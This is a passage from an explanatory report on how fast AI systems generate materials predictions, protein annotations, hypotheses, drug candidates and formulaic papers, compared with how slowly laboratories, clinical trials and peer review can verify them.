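No laboratory intends to make most of the 381,000 crystals, so the best way to estimate the backlog is to look at what people want the materials for. Merchant and colleagues found 528 GNoME crystals that might conduct lithium ions in batteries. At the A-Lab's pace, one laboratory could try to make them all in about five months.

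Suppose researchers listed 528 crystals for each of a hundred different uses, with no crystal on more than one list. The lists would cover 52,800 crystals, or 14% of the total, and ten laboratories like the A-Lab would need about four years to try to make them. Even on this generous assumption, 86% of the predicted crystals would go unused, and the real share is probably well above that. A more precise estimate would be guesswork, because few companies publish how many predicted materials they try to make, and MIT has disavowed the best-known study of AI in a corporate materials laboratory.

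In self-driving laboratories, AI systems also have little opportunity to propose materials faster than they can be tested. In the lithium campaign, AI agents proposed 263 of the 352 samples and used the results of earlier batches to design the next one, so a long queue of untested candidates would have been useless.

The existing materials backlog is mostly in identification and testing. It includes samples that laboratories have made but can't identify with confidence, such as the four inconclusive A-Lab compounds and the four unidentified products in Florida. These numbers are tiny compared with the thousands of software flaws awaiting review, but they would grow if laboratories bought robots faster than they trained X-ray specialists.

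## How far do AI predictions in biology outrun laboratory tests?

Unlike most of GNoME's crystals, which have never existed, the proteins in biology's databases come from real organisms. Machines read an organism's DNA, and software translates each gene into the chain of amino acids it encodes. Software then infers the protein's properties, mainly its shape and function, and these inferences are the unverified part. Databases now contain such inferences for more than 200 million proteins, and laboratories have tested well under 1% of them.

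### Reviewed and unreviewed proteins

UniProt, the standard catalog of proteins, has two parts. In Swiss-Prot, trained curators read the literature and write or approve each entry. In TrEMBL, software fills in each entry from the protein's sequence. In January 2026, Swiss-Prot had 574,627 reviewed entries and TrEMBL had 202,556,314 unreviewed ones (UniProt, 2026). The table compares these totals with approximate earlier ones.

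| Year | Reviewed entries | Unreviewed entries | Unreviewed per reviewed entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 0.51 million | 10 million | 20 |
| 2020 | 0.56 million | 190 million | 340 |
| 2022 | 0.57 million | 227 million | 400 |
| 2026 | 0.57 million | 203 million | 350 |

The number of entries fell recently because UniProt changed which ones it keeps, not because curators are catching up. UniProt (2025) announced that from 2026 it would mainly keep proteins from a chosen set of reference genomes, along with reviewed entries and those backed by certain experimental data. Tens of millions of entries therefore left the catalog without being checked.

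By 4 November 2026, the reviewed part had grown to 576,073 entries, according to UniProt's latest statistics (2026). That is 1,446 more than in January, or about five a day. At this pace, curators would need more than 100,000 years to review the rest. Nobody intends to do that, so most of the unreviewed entries are idle stock. The growth figure understates the curators' work because they also update old entries.

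Even among reviewed entries, only 21% have direct evidence that the protein exists. For 67%, curators infer its existence from a similar protein, usually in another species. Direct evidence that a protein exists also doesn't show what it does.

### A thousand predicted structures for each measured one

AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, has produced an even larger gap. EMBL-EBI's *AlphaFold Database release notes* list 241,070,489 predicted structures. The Protein Data Bank, which collects laboratory-measured structures, has roughly 250,000 and gains around 15,000 a year. Many of those are repeat measurements of the same proteins, so there are more than a thousand predicted structures for every protein measured.

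Few biologists are waiting for the other 240 million protein structures to be measured, because a predicted structure is often good enough for their work. For example, a biologist attaching a fluorescent tag to a protein mainly needs to know which end sticks out.

AlphaFold's confidence score for each part of a structure works well as a screen. A user can discard the doubtful parts in seconds. In March 2026 the AlphaFold database added 1.7 million predicted protein complexes that met a high-confidence threshold, and made another 18 million less certain ones available separately.

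AlphaFold's confidence score can't replace a measurement when details matter. Terwilliger and colleagues (2023) compared AlphaFold's predictions with high-quality crystal data. Even in the parts with the highest confidence, the typical error was about twice that of a good experimental structure, and about 10% of these parts had errors large enough to mislead someone designing a drug. The score also doesn't cover anything AlphaFold wasn't used to predict, such as which reaction an enzyme speeds up or how its shape changes when another molecule binds to it.

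Stored predictions also go out of date. AZoLifeSciences' *AlphaSync Brings Continuous Updates to Global Protein Structure Predictions* (2025) explains that if a biologist corrects a protein's sequence, the old structure stays in the database until someone runs the prediction again. The latest full update of the AlphaFold database removed 39 million structures and changed about 277,000.

Predictions can also make laboratory tests easier. Crystallographers often use an AlphaFold model as the starting point for interpreting their data, and finding that starting point used to be one of the harder steps. In the crossing formula, AlphaFold has raised both *s* and *g*, but *s* by far less.

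### How a wrong label spreads

Software often labels a new protein by copying the label of a similar one. Suppose a laboratory showed that protein A breaks down a certain sugar. Protein B resembles A, so the software gives it the same label, although B breaks down a different sugar. Protein C's closest match is B, so the software copies the label again. Nobody has tested B or C. If a curator later corrects B, C keeps the wrong label until someone repeats the comparison.

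If each copy has a 5% chance of introducing an error, a label that software has copied ten times in a row is wrong about 40% of the time. A biologist looking at the last entry usually can't tell how many times the label has been copied.

In *Annotation Error in Public Databases*, Schnoes, Brown and colleagues (2009) checked how four databases labeled members of 37 enzyme families whose functions had been established by experiment. Almost all of Swiss-Prot's labels were correct. In TrEMBL and the other two databases, the average error rate ranged from 5% to 63% across the six larger groups to which the families belonged. In ten families, more than 80% of the labels were wrong in at least one database.

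Rembeza and Engqvist (2021) tested 122 proteins from one class of enzymes in the laboratory and concluded that at least 78% of the sequences in the class had the wrong label. Reading the database entries would not have revealed these errors. One class can't represent the whole database.

Kim and colleagues (2023) used a neural network to predict the functions of about 450 uncharacterized proteins in the bacterium *E. coli*, and tested three of the predictions in the laboratory. De Crécy-Lagard and colleagues (2025) reviewed the predictions and found that UniProt already listed 135 of the supposedly new functions, and that another 148 predictions assigned the same very specific functions to implausibly many proteins. Earlier experiments also contradicted one of the three functions that the laboratory tests had seemed to confirm, a conflict that took a specialist in that protein family to notice.

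According to the International Society for Biocuration's *Biocuration Insights*, UniProt now uses a language model, ProtNLM, to name some unreviewed proteins, and curators need to validate such predictions. UniProt gains five new reviewed entries a day, so curators will validate very few of them.

### Systems that propose hypotheses

Language models have now begun to propose explanations and treatments, which are harder to test than a protein's name.

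Google's AI co-scientist, announced in February 2025, runs several AI agents that suggest hypotheses, criticize them and rank them against each other. One test covered about 2,300 approved drugs and 33 types of cancer, or nearly 76,000 pairings. Experts helped choose a shortlist, and the researchers tried five drugs on leukemia cells. Three inhibited the cells at doses realistic for patients. The researchers also tried three drugs with no earlier evidence against this leukemia, and one worked. Four out of eight is a good result, but the experts deserve part of the credit, and many drugs kill cancer cells in a dish without helping patients.

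The co-scientist also suggested three kinds of drug target for liver scarring, and drugs against two of them reduced scarring in small pieces of liver tissue grown from human cells.

The system's most famous result needed no new experiment because José Penadés and his colleagues at Imperial College London had already spent about ten years working out how certain pieces of DNA move between species of bacteria. Their unpublished answer was that the DNA borrows tails from different viruses, and the system put it at the top of its list in two days. However, New Scientist reported that a 2023 paper by the same team had already described part of this mechanism, so the system did not have to reproduce all ten years of work.

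Robin, an AI system from the nonprofit laboratory FutureHouse, looked for a treatment for dry macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness. It proposed helping cells at the back of the eye clear away debris and chose ten drugs to try. After researchers tested them, Robin analyzed the data and suggested more. The best was ripasudil, a glaucoma drug, which increased debris clearance 7.5-fold. The project took about two and a half months, including the writing. The evidence came from cells in a dish, and nobody had shown that the drug saves anyone's sight.

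Kosmos, from the FutureHouse spin-out Edison Scientific, mostly analyzes existing data. In a run of up to 12 hours, it reads about 1,500 papers and writes about 42,000 lines of code. Its developers asked scientists to check 102 statements from its reports, and the scientists judged 79% of them accurate. Accuracy was 86% for statements about data analysis but 58% for those that combined several results into an interpretation. If errors were independent, a report containing ten statements would have about a one in ten chance of being entirely accurate, so the reader has to check each statement.

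Kosmos's developers presented seven discoveries, three of which matched results that human researchers had already obtained but the system had not seen. Comparing a hypothesis with existing results can verify it without a new experiment, but this doesn't work for the results people most want from AI, which nobody has obtained yet.

### The enzyme system

Anthropic's search for the enzyme system it announced in September 2026 shows how quickly AI can now find candidates and how much work remains afterward. The company's scientists asked Claude to search public databases for unusual reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* reports that 950 AI agents worked for 21 hours, picked out 3,500 candidates and narrowed them to 20.

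One AI agent found repeating DNA beside the gene for a reverse transcriptase in viruses that infect bacteria. The repeats resembled those in CRISPR, the bacterial defense system that biologists turned into a gene-editing tool. Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues named the system ART in *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*.

Anyone can confirm that the repeats exist by looking up the sequence. Anthropic's scientists also showed in the laboratory that the repeats give rise to separate short RNA molecules, according to Goel (2026), in *Claude AI discovers CRISPR-like gene-editing system*. Researchers still have to find out whether the enzyme is active, whether it uses those RNAs, and what the virus gains from the system, according to Diario TI's *Anthropic usa agentes de Claude para hallar un patrón biológico inédito*. SMARTmania's *Claude prošel miliardy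 genetických záznamů a našel ve virech něco* notes that the system also lacks the cas genes, which encode CRISPR's cutting proteins.

Days after the announcement, Mario Rodríguez Mestre of the University of Copenhagen told reporters that his group had already found the system but had not yet published it. According to The Insider's *«Открытые» ИИ Anthropic ферменты биолог Марио Родригес Местре четыре года изучал*, he says he found the enzymes in 2022 and the RNAs more than a year before Anthropic's announcement. He had also uploaded drafts of his thesis to Claude. Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations, that its biologists could not access them, and that it knew of no earlier publication describing ART.

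Mestre told CNN that he couldn't show Anthropic had taken his work. He thought it more plausible that the search had involved more prior knowledge and human direction than the company suggested. A 2021 paper had already described the enzyme and the stretch of DNA next to it.

If the two groups worked separately, their agreement is some evidence that the pattern is real, but it is weaker evidence than an independent repeat because, according to Mestre, both relied on data from the same 2022 experiment. If Claude had somehow learned from his drafts, the agreement would be almost useless as a check. In either case, the agreement wouldn't show what the system does.

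Aaron Engelhart, a geneticist at the University of Minnesota, called the results "very interesting" but preliminary. Gustavo Sudre of King's College London said that most of the work is in turning an interesting pattern into useful knowledge. For example, a company that ran one such search a week would have about 1,000 promising reports a year. If working out what each system does took one scientist a year, the company would need 1,000 scientists. Yoon's paper has six authors, and a team that size would have to leave nearly all the reports uninvestigated.

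### What the laboratory checks cost

The costs and times in this table are rough and vary widely with the organism, the disease and the laboratory's existing equipment.

| Check | Time | Cost | What it can show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binding test | Weeks | Hundreds of dollars per protein | Whether two molecules stick together |
| Cell assay | Days to weeks | Hundreds to thousands of dollars per drug | Whether the drug changes the cells |
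| Mouse study | Months | Tens of thousands of dollars or more | Whether there is an effect in a living animal |
| Independent repeat | Months to years | Up to as much as the original study, or more | Whether another laboratory gets the same result |

The best figures on independent repeats come from the Reproducibility Project: Cancer Biology. Its organizers planned to repeat 193 experiments from 53 prominent papers and completed 50 experiments from 23 of them. Each experiment cost about $53,000 on average. The average study took 197 weeks, or almost four years, and the experiments took only part of that time. None of the original papers described its methods fully enough for another laboratory to repeat the work without asking the authors, and many authors didn't help. The repeated effects were typically 85% smaller than the originals.

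Some of this delay is waiting time that AI could reduce. In Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026), Claude interpreted the raw data that show whether a chemist has made the intended molecule. Its analysis took 23 minutes and agreed with the contract laboratory's. A chemist usually needs half an hour to an hour, but the laboratory's report arrived four days after the first measurement because its chemists were busy with other work. AI can do much less to speed up experiments on cell cultures or mice.

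### When one experiment can test thousands of claims

Biologists can avoid much of the cost of individual tests by pooling them. In a pooled CRISPR screen, they switch off a different gene in each cell, grow the cells together and see which ones survive. The RNA that directs CRISPR to its gene also acts as a label, so a sequencing machine can count all the labels at once.

A pooled screen of all 20,000 or so human genes, with four RNAs per gene and 500 cells per RNA, needs 40 million cells. These fit in a few flasks, and the experiment takes weeks. Tsuboyama and colleagues (2023) used another pooled method to measure how stably small proteins fold, and could test up to 900,000 of them in a week. AI predictions of which genes a cancer cell needs, or which mutations destabilize a protein, are therefore unlikely to cause a backlog.

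Biologists still have to retest the hits from a pooled screen, either one by one or in a smaller pool with more cells for each gene, because most hits are false when few of the genes matter. If 100 of 20,000 genes matter, a screen that detects 80% of them and wrongly picks 1% of the others yields 80 true hits and 199 false ones.

Pooling works only when each version carries a machine-readable label, its effect stays inside the labeled cell, and one measurement suits every claim. Ordinary drugs fail the first two conditions, because a drug added to the flask reaches every cell. Researchers can test thousands of drugs by giving each its own small well, but then the cost grows with the number of drugs. Proteins that cells release are also difficult to pool, because they affect neighboring cells.

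Gene combinations soon become too numerous for any pooled screen. The 20,000 genes form about 200 million pairs, and screening all of them at the same depth would take thousands of times as many cells as screening single genes.

Claims about mechanism often fail the third condition. To find out what ART does, a biologist might need to purify the enzyme, remove the repeats from the virus and then watch an infection. The other 19 reports on Anthropic's list would need different experiments. Testing effects on a whole organ, memory or aging usually requires an animal or a person, because a flask of cells has none of these.

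### Binding is quick to check, and benefit is slow

Laboratories can quickly check whether a protein attaches to its target, and AI is getting better at designing proteins that do. Anthropic asked Claude to design small proteins that attach to 15 targets, many of them related to disease. Two outside companies made and tested 1,320 designs, and 354 (27%) attached to their targets, compared with a usual rate of 10% to 15%. Claude succeeded at least once against 14 of the targets, but all 90 designs for the other one failed. Even a binding test doesn't always give an answer, and Anthropic left out a sixteenth target because the protein clumped together and made the results inconclusive.

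The laboratories tested every design, so there was no backlog at this stage. The results come from Anthropic, which sells Claude, but other companies did the measurements and it published the data. Anthropic plans further tests to confirm the success rate.

A protein that attaches to its target may still do nothing useful. It might attach to the wrong side, fall apart in the blood or provoke the immune system. Anthropic itself calls a strong binder "just the first step" toward a drug. If one mouse study costs $50,000, testing all 354 binders in mice would cost $17.7 million, while testing only the best one for each of the 14 targets would cost $700,000. A sensible laboratory would choose the second option and leave 340 binders untested in mice. Only the few that succeed in animals would have any chance of reaching a trial in people.

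## How much AI-generated medical research can clinical trials absorb?

A drug that succeeds in animals has to compete for patients and money with every other drug in clinical trials. So far, only a small share of these drugs have come from AI. AI has produced many more predictions that existing drugs will treat other diseases, and has probably helped people write thousands of statistical papers based on public health data. Trials will test hardly any of these predictions or the papers' findings.

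### What a trial takes

Phase I trials test whether a drug is safe and measure how the body handles it, usually in healthy volunteers. Phase II trials test whether it shows signs of working in patients and help doctors choose the dose. Phase III trials compare it with a placebo or an existing treatment in a much larger group. The participant numbers and durations in the table are the FDA's general figures, and the costs are rough estimates because they vary widely between diseases.

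| Phase | Participants | Duration | Cost of one trial | Share of drugs that succeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 20 to 100 | Several months | A few million dollars | 40% to 65% |
| II | Up to several hundred | Several months to two years | $7 million to $20 million | About 40% |
| III | 300 to 3,000 | One to four years | Tens of millions of dollars or more | About 46% |

The success rates for phases I and II are historical averages from *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery*. The phase III rate comes from a study of 640 trials described in *The role of artificial intelligence in hastening time to recruitment*. Of those trials, 54% failed, most often because the drug didn't work well enough. If half the drugs pass phase I, about 9% pass all three phases (0.5 × 0.4 × 0.46), close to the usual estimate of one in ten. Fewer than 5% of cancer drugs pass, and their three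 phases take an average of 10.8 years and $671 million, including the cost of failed drugs and of capital.

Money can't shorten all of this, because a trial has to last long enough for untreated patients to get measurably worse. Idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis (IPF), for example, gradually scars the lungs. Doctors track it by measuring forced vital capacity, the amount of air a patient can blow out after a full breath. In one trial, 17 patients on a placebo lost an average of 20 milliliters in 12 weeks, but the 95% confidence interval ran from a loss of 116 to a gain of 76. With so few patients, nobody could show in 12 weeks that a drug had slowed a decline that small. Two earlier trials of the IPF drug nintedanib ran for 52 weeks at 205 sites in 24 countries, according to *Analysis of body mass index, weight loss and progression*. More sites would have enrolled patients faster, but each patient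 would still have needed the full 52 weeks.

### AI-discovered drugs in trials

In 2024, Jayatunga and colleagues found that companies built around AI had put 75 drugs and vaccines into trials since 2015. According to *The Omics‐Driven Machine Learning Path to Cost‐Effective Precision Medicine*, 21 of the 24 with phase I results had succeeded, as had four of the ten with phase II results. A newer count, presented to the American Society of Clinical Oncology in 2026, included 117 drugs from 63 companies. Sixty had completed phase I and eight had completed phase II, according to *AI-Discovered Drugs in Clinical Trials 2026*, a survey by IntuitionLabs, a consultancy that advises drug companies on AI.

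An increase from 75 to 117 in about two and a half years means doubling roughly every four years. IntuitionLabs also cites a tracker that counted about two dozen drugs in late 2023 and 173 in early 2026, which means doubling about every nine months. The tracker's starting figure is hard to believe, because Jayatunga and colleagues had already found 67 drugs still in trials in 2023. Some of the confusion comes from the term "AI-discovered", which can mean that AI chose the biological target and designed the molecule, or only that AI sped up one step.

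Even the higher count is small next to the 6,147 drugs that were in clinical development when Jayatunga and colleagues made their count. If that total hasn't changed much, AI-discovered drugs make up 2% to 3% of it. Two of the most advanced are in phase III. One is an antibody for severe asthma, which Generate:Biomedicines began testing in December 2025 in two trials that will enroll about 1,600 patients. The other is rentosertib, for IPF. Regulators hadn't approved any AI-discovered drug by July 2026, and a banker told Axios' *Pro Rata* early in the year that the first US approval was probably two or three years away.

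The high phase I success rate does not show that AI-discovered drugs are more likely to help patients. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* explains that phase I mostly tests the molecule, and AI seems to be good at designing molecules that the body tolerates. Phase II tests whether acting on the chosen target helps patients, and AI-discovered drugs have done about as well as others in that phase. Critics add that many AI projects work on well-understood targets, where safety problems are less likely anyway. The samples are also small. With four successes out of ten, the true phase II rate could be from about 17% to 69%. More recently, IQVIA (2026), which provides data and trial services to drugmakers, found a 75% phase I success rate for AI-enabled drugs at small companies over the latest three years.

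If phase I success rises and phase II success doesn't, more drugs reach the larger trials. Of 100 drugs that enter phase I, 50 reach phase II at a 50% success rate, and 20 reach phase III if 40% of those succeed. At the 87% phase I success rate that Jayatunga and colleagues found, 87 reach phase II and 35 reach phase III. The later phases then need about three-quarters more patients, even though the same number of drugs entered trials.

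Cancer trials will probably be strained first, since about half of the studies of AI-discovered drugs are in cancer. One analysis found that a quarter of all cancer trials failed to enroll enough patients for a reliable result, and that 18% closed with less than half their target number. Strict entry rules and distant hospitals also keep people out, so these figures don't prove a shortage of patients. But trials of new drugs for the same cancer will have to recruit in the same hospitals. IQVIA found that development times across the industry are as long as at any point in the past decade, so AI hasn't yet sped up the whole process.

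### The rentosertib trials

Rentosertib is the best test so far of whether AI can find both a new target and a drug for it. Insilico Medicine, a Hong Kong-listed company, used AI to identify the protein TNIK as a cause of scarring and then to design rentosertib to block it. According to *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models*, getting from the target to a compound ready for further testing took about 18 months, and a phase I trial in 78 healthy volunteers followed.

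In *A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis*, Xu, Ren and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 71 patients in China to take a placebo or one of three doses of the drug for 12 weeks. This was a phase IIa trial, a small, early form of phase II, and neither the patients nor their doctors knew who was taking what. The trial mainly tested safety. Side effects occurred in 72% to 83% of patients on the drug and 71% of those on the placebo. Liver problems and diarrhea were the most common reasons for stopping treatment.

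Lung capacity rose by an average of 98 milliliters in the 18 patients on the highest dose, with a 95% confidence interval from 11 to 186, and fell by 20 in the placebo group. The difference is about 119 milliliters, and combining the two groups' intervals gives a rough range of −11 to 248, which just includes zero. Xu and colleagues also emphasized the result from the highest dose, and the best of three small groups tends to look better than it really is. The result justifies a larger trial, as Xu and colleagues concluded, but not treating patients with the drug.

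On 9 September 2026, Insilico Medicine (2026) announced the first patient in the larger trial, a phase III study that will enroll 320 people at 47 centers in China and treat them for 52 weeks. The lead investigator expects approval to take three to four years from the start of the trial "under favorable conditions". If so, a drug whose design took 18 months will reach patients in 2029 or 2030, around eight years after the first volunteer took it.

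### Tens of millions of possible treatments

Computers can also look for new uses for old drugs. Researchers build a network that links drugs, genes, symptoms and diseases, and train a model on known treatments. The model then scores every other pairing of a drug with a disease. TxGNN, a Harvard model published in 2024, covers 7,957 drugs and 17,080 diseases, or 136 million pairs.

Every Cure, a nonprofit, does the same for about 3,000 FDA-approved drugs. With TxGNN's list of diseases, that would be 51 million pairs. Its co-founder David Fajgenbaum, a doctor, had nearly died five times of a rare disease when he studied his own blood and decided to try sirolimus, a drug for kidney transplant patients. He has been in remission for more than 11 years, according to Every Cure's *2025 Annual Report* (2026). He found that match by hand, and this is only one case, but it shows why people want the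 search done for every disease.

The scores are a very early screening step. Every Cure warns users that they show "biological plausibility, not repurposing potential". A drug might plausibly affect a disease but still be too weak at a safe dose, or worse than the treatment patients already take.

ARPA-H, a US government agency, funds Every Cure's work through its *MATRIX* program, which plans to take at least 30 of the best matches into laboratory or clinical testing. The agency will provide up to $76 million over three years, according to Global Genes' *ARPA-H to Provide Every Cure up to $76 Million* (2026). That is one test for about every 1.7 million drug-disease pairs. Most pairs are nonsense, but if only one in a thousand were worth testing, there would still be 51,000 to test, eight times the number of drugs in clinical development worldwide. At 100 patients per pair, phase II trials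 alone would need 5.1 million patients.

Spread over 30 matches, $76 million is about $2.5 million each, less than a typical phase II trial costs. Another nonprofit, Cures Within Reach, chose six trials in February 2026 to test AI predictions, including a seizure drug for a rare genetic syndrome and a malaria drug for children with schistosomiasis, according to its *AI Validation*. The number of patients also limits trials for rare diseases. If doctors know of only 100 people with a disease, they can hardly run two trials of 60 patients at the same time.

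### Why the queue for trials stays short

Few of these pairs will join the queue for a trial, because a trial needs funding first. An old drug has usually lost its patent, so a company that proved a new use would compete with every other manufacturer of the same pill. Every Cure puts the cost of repurposing a drug at under 1% of the cost of developing a new one. The common estimate for a new drug is $2.6 billion, so repurposing would cost less than $26 million. That is cheap for a drug company with a patent but a lot for a charity.

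New drugs have patents, but they still need laboratory and animal tests and a regulator's permission before anyone can test them in people. By April 2026, Insilico had chosen 30 compounds for development and had permission to test 13 products in people. In the United States, the FDA has 30 days to object to a proposed trial, but preparing the evidence and funding the trial take much longer.

Companies also abandon drugs that have not failed in trials. Absci, which designs antibodies with AI, found that its first antibody stayed in the body longer than older competing drugs, then decided not to pay for further development and looked for a partner. Bristol Myers Squibb dropped an AI-designed drug in 2025 as part of a $1.5 billion cost-cutting plan. These drugs leave the queue before trials establish whether they work, much like the bug reports that software maintainers close in bulk.

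The number of drugs in trials is therefore a poor measure of how many drugs AI systems have proposed. Molecules that nobody pays to test accumulate unused, as predicted crystals do, although a company with more candidates may pick better ones. The queue for trials would grow if investors funded more trials than hospitals could staff and enroll enough patients for, but for now there are too few AI-discovered drugs to cause that.

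### Papers mined from health surveys

Researchers can write medical papers without permission or a large budget. The National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey (NHANES) interviews and examines about 10,000 Americans in each two-year round and publishes the data. The latest round has more than 700 variables, which free software can download automatically.

Anyone can test whether two variables are related, and 700 variables make about 245,000 pairs. By convention, a result counts as significant if chance alone would produce one at least as strong less than 5% of the time. Even if none of the variables were related, about 12,000 pairs would count as significant. An author who reports only the significant pairs can publish many false findings without faking anything.

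*Explosion of formulaic research articles, including inappropriate study designs and false discoveries* (Suchak, Aliu and colleagues, 2025) reports a deliberately narrow search for NHANES papers that link a single factor to a health condition. The search found an average of four a year from 2014 to 2021, then 33 in 2022, 82 in 2023 and 190 in 2024 up to 9 October. The total number of papers that mention NHANES rose from 4,926 in 2023 to 7,876 in 2024.

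Depression was the most studied condition, with 28 papers, each on a different factor or a new analysis of one already studied. Suchak and colleagues treated the 28 as a single study with 28 tests and applied a strict correction for false discoveries, called Benjamini–Yekutieli, which left only 13 significant. The more common Benjamini–Hochberg correction would have kept all 28, because every paper had already passed the 5% threshold. Neither correction counts unpublished tests, and if those were included, many more of the 28 would probably fail.

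The choice of data is also suspicious. Fourteen papers studied one measure of inflammation, and ten of them used only some of the available years. Two papers linked that measure to diabetes, one using data from 2003 to 2018 and the other using data from 2017 to 2020, although diabetes data were available from 1999 to 2020. An author may have a good reason to leave out some years, but trying different ranges until a result appears could leave the same gaps.

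A follow-up, *Quantifying new threats to health and biomedical literature integrity* (Spick, Onoja and colleagues, 2026), examined 36 health data sources and found the same pattern in nine, where the number of papers had grown much faster than the earlier trend and titles had become more alike. Papers using these nine sources, which include NHANES and the FDA's database of reported side effects, rose from 7,655 in 2022 to 23,005 in 2025. The 2025 total was 11,577 higher than the trend predicted.

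Neither study shows directly that AI wrote the papers, but the surge began around when ChatGPT appeared, and the papers follow templates that a language model could easily fill in. Spick and colleagues acknowledge that they can't distinguish paper mills, which sell authorship, from individuals using chatbots. Some of the growth is legitimate, since UK Biobank, another of the nine, released new data during the period.

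These papers take up reviewers' time even if nobody ever tests their claims. If each of the 11,577 extra papers had two reviewers who spent five hours each, reviewing them took about 116,000 hours in 2025, not counting papers that journals rejected. *More science friction for less science fiction* (Byrne and Stender, 2025) describes similar manuscripts overwhelming some journals. *Epidemiological Alchemy in the AI Era Comes Under Close Scrutiny* (Ide and Nakayama, 2026) reports that the publishers PLOS and Frontiers have since stopped considering studies based on NHANES without additional research.

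Spick and colleagues want data providers to approve each use, and researchers to register their analysis before they see the data. They also raise the more radical option of journals treating any simple link between two variables in a public dataset as if it were already online and refusing to publish it. That would leave thousands of papers unwritten.

Many of the claims would be easy to check at first. NHANES recruits new people for every round, so a researcher could test a link found in data up to 2020 on the 2021 to 2023 round, if it recorded the same variables. An AI system could run thousands of these tests in a day. The tests would eliminate most chance findings, but a new round would repeat any bias built into the survey, and showing that changing a person's diet or vitamin level prevents the disease would still require a trial.

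### Can trials go faster?

Researchers can shorten a trial by measuring a surrogate, which changes sooner than the outcome patients care about. Rentosertib's phase III trial measures lung capacity because IPF patients live three to four years on average after diagnosis, and counting deaths would take a longer or larger trial. But a drug can improve a surrogate without improving the outcome. In the 1980s, doctors gave heart attack survivors drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, a known warning sign of death. In a later trial that counted deaths, more patients died on two of the drugs than on placebo.

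Platform trials need fewer patients because they test several drugs against one control group. Five separate trials with 100 patients in each group need 1,000 patients, while a platform with a shared control group needs 600. Britain's RECOVERY trial used this approach for COVID-19 and found in about 100 days that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, reduced deaths. It could enrol thousands of hospital patients and measure its outcome after 28 days, which a trial for a slow lung disease could not do. If patients in the shared control group happen to do unusually badly, all five drugs also look better than they are. The 40% saving happens only once, so if the number of AI-discovered drugs keeps doubling every four years, it delays the point at which trials fill up by about three years.

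In an adaptive trial, researchers look at the results partway through and can drop a weak dose or stop early, which spares patients useless treatment. However, a trial that stops early because the drug looks good tends to overstate the benefit, and a drug that works slowly may be dropped too soon.

The most ambitious proposal is to replace some or all of the placebo group with a model's predictions of how patients would have done without treatment. The rentosertib trial shows the risk of doing this. Its placebo patients lost 20 milliliters of lung capacity in 12 weeks, while those in the nintedanib trials lost a little over 200 a year, or about 50 in 12 weeks. If Insilico had compared its drug with the placebo patients from the nintedanib trials, the benefit would have looked like about 150 milliliters instead of 119. The extra 30 would have come from differences between the two groups of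 patients and their other treatments, or from chance.

A safer version keeps a real, randomized placebo group and uses the predictions only to reduce noise in the results. The number of patients needed falls by a fraction equal to the square of the correlation between predicted and actual outcomes. At a correlation of 0.5, a trial needs 25% fewer patients, so a version of the rentosertib trial could enroll 240 people instead of 320, but it would still have to follow each of them for 52 weeks.

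## Who checks AI-assisted social science?

Peer review is the only check most social science papers get. Two or three academics read the manuscript and judge its argument and methods, but they rarely rerun the analysis and almost never collect new data. In 2012, Matthew Makel, Jonathan Plucker and Boyd Hegarty estimated that about 1% of psychology papers were replications. A paper can therefore pass peer review and influence policy for years before anyone verifies its findings.

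Some economics journals do more. The *Economic Journal*'s data editors check the authors' files and confirm that they produce the published results, according to *Read the Paper, Write the Code* (Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues, 2026). This check reproduces the results but does not test whether they replicate in a new study.

### About half of the tested findings replicate

The broadest evidence comes from Systematizing Confidence in Open Research and Evidence (SCORE), a program funded by DARPA, the US military's research agency. It began in 2019 and involved 865 researchers, according to the Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026). The researchers examined papers published between 2009 and 2018, before chatbots could have helped write them.

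In *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026), Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues listed 1,500 eligible papers, started replicating 198 and finished 164. The typical replication had 545 participants or other units, compared with 206 in the original study, and would almost certainly have detected an effect as large as the original.

Findings from 49% of the papers replicated, meaning the new data showed a statistically significant effect with the same pattern. The typical correlation fell from 0.25 to 0.10, so the original relationships explained about 6% of the variation in the outcome and the replications about 1%. Replication rates ranged from 43% in economics to 63% in education, but the education figure is based on only 13 papers.

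The 49% replication rate is only a rough estimate of the share of original findings that are true. Tyner and colleagues tried 13 definitions of success, which gave rates from 29% to 75%. A replication can also succeed because it repeats a flaw in the original design. The study included only positive results, which tend to overstate effects, so the replications were likely to find smaller ones.

Earlier projects had similar results. According to *PaperRepro* (2026), the Open Science Collaboration took more than five years to repeat 100 psychology studies and found a significant effect in 36% of the replications. In 2018, the Many Labs 2 project retested 28 well-known psychology findings with thousands of participants around the world and replicated about half.

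Reproduction succeeds more often where authors share their files. The Institute for Replication, a network of researchers, rechecked 110 papers from leading economics and political science journals. Brodeur, Mikola and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducibility and robustness of economics and political science research*, report that more than 85% of the claims were reproducible. When they analyzed the same data in other reasonable ways, 72% of the significant estimates stayed significant and kept their direction.

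Saunders's *Half the Building Is Still Standing (Or, On Nature's SocSci Replication Piece)* puts SCORE's own reproduction rate at only 54%. SCORE's papers were older and came from more fields. Western University's *Can Published Findings Be Reproduced?* explains that most results reproduced when the data and code were available, but that most papers didn't share them.

| Project | Check | Papers | People or time | Result |
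|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open Science Collaboration | Replication | 100 | More than five years | 36% replicated |
| SCORE | Replication | 164 | About six years | 49% replicated |
| Institute for Replication | Reproduction and alternative analyses | 110 | 347 researchers | More than 85% reproduced |

SCORE completed about 27 replications a year. At that pace, it would need about 50 years to replicate the 1,336 eligible papers it didn't finish, and those are a small sample of the papers their journals published in one decade.

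### More papers for the same reviewers

The management journal *Organization Science* has published a detailed record of how AI has affected its workload. In *More Versus Better* (2026), Gartenberg, Hasan and colleagues analyzed all 6,957 first submissions from January 2021 to February 2026 and the 10,389 reviews that arrived as text. The text reviews were 79% of the total, so the journal received about 13,000 reviews. At five hours each, they would have taken about 66,000 hours, the full-time work of six people over the whole period.

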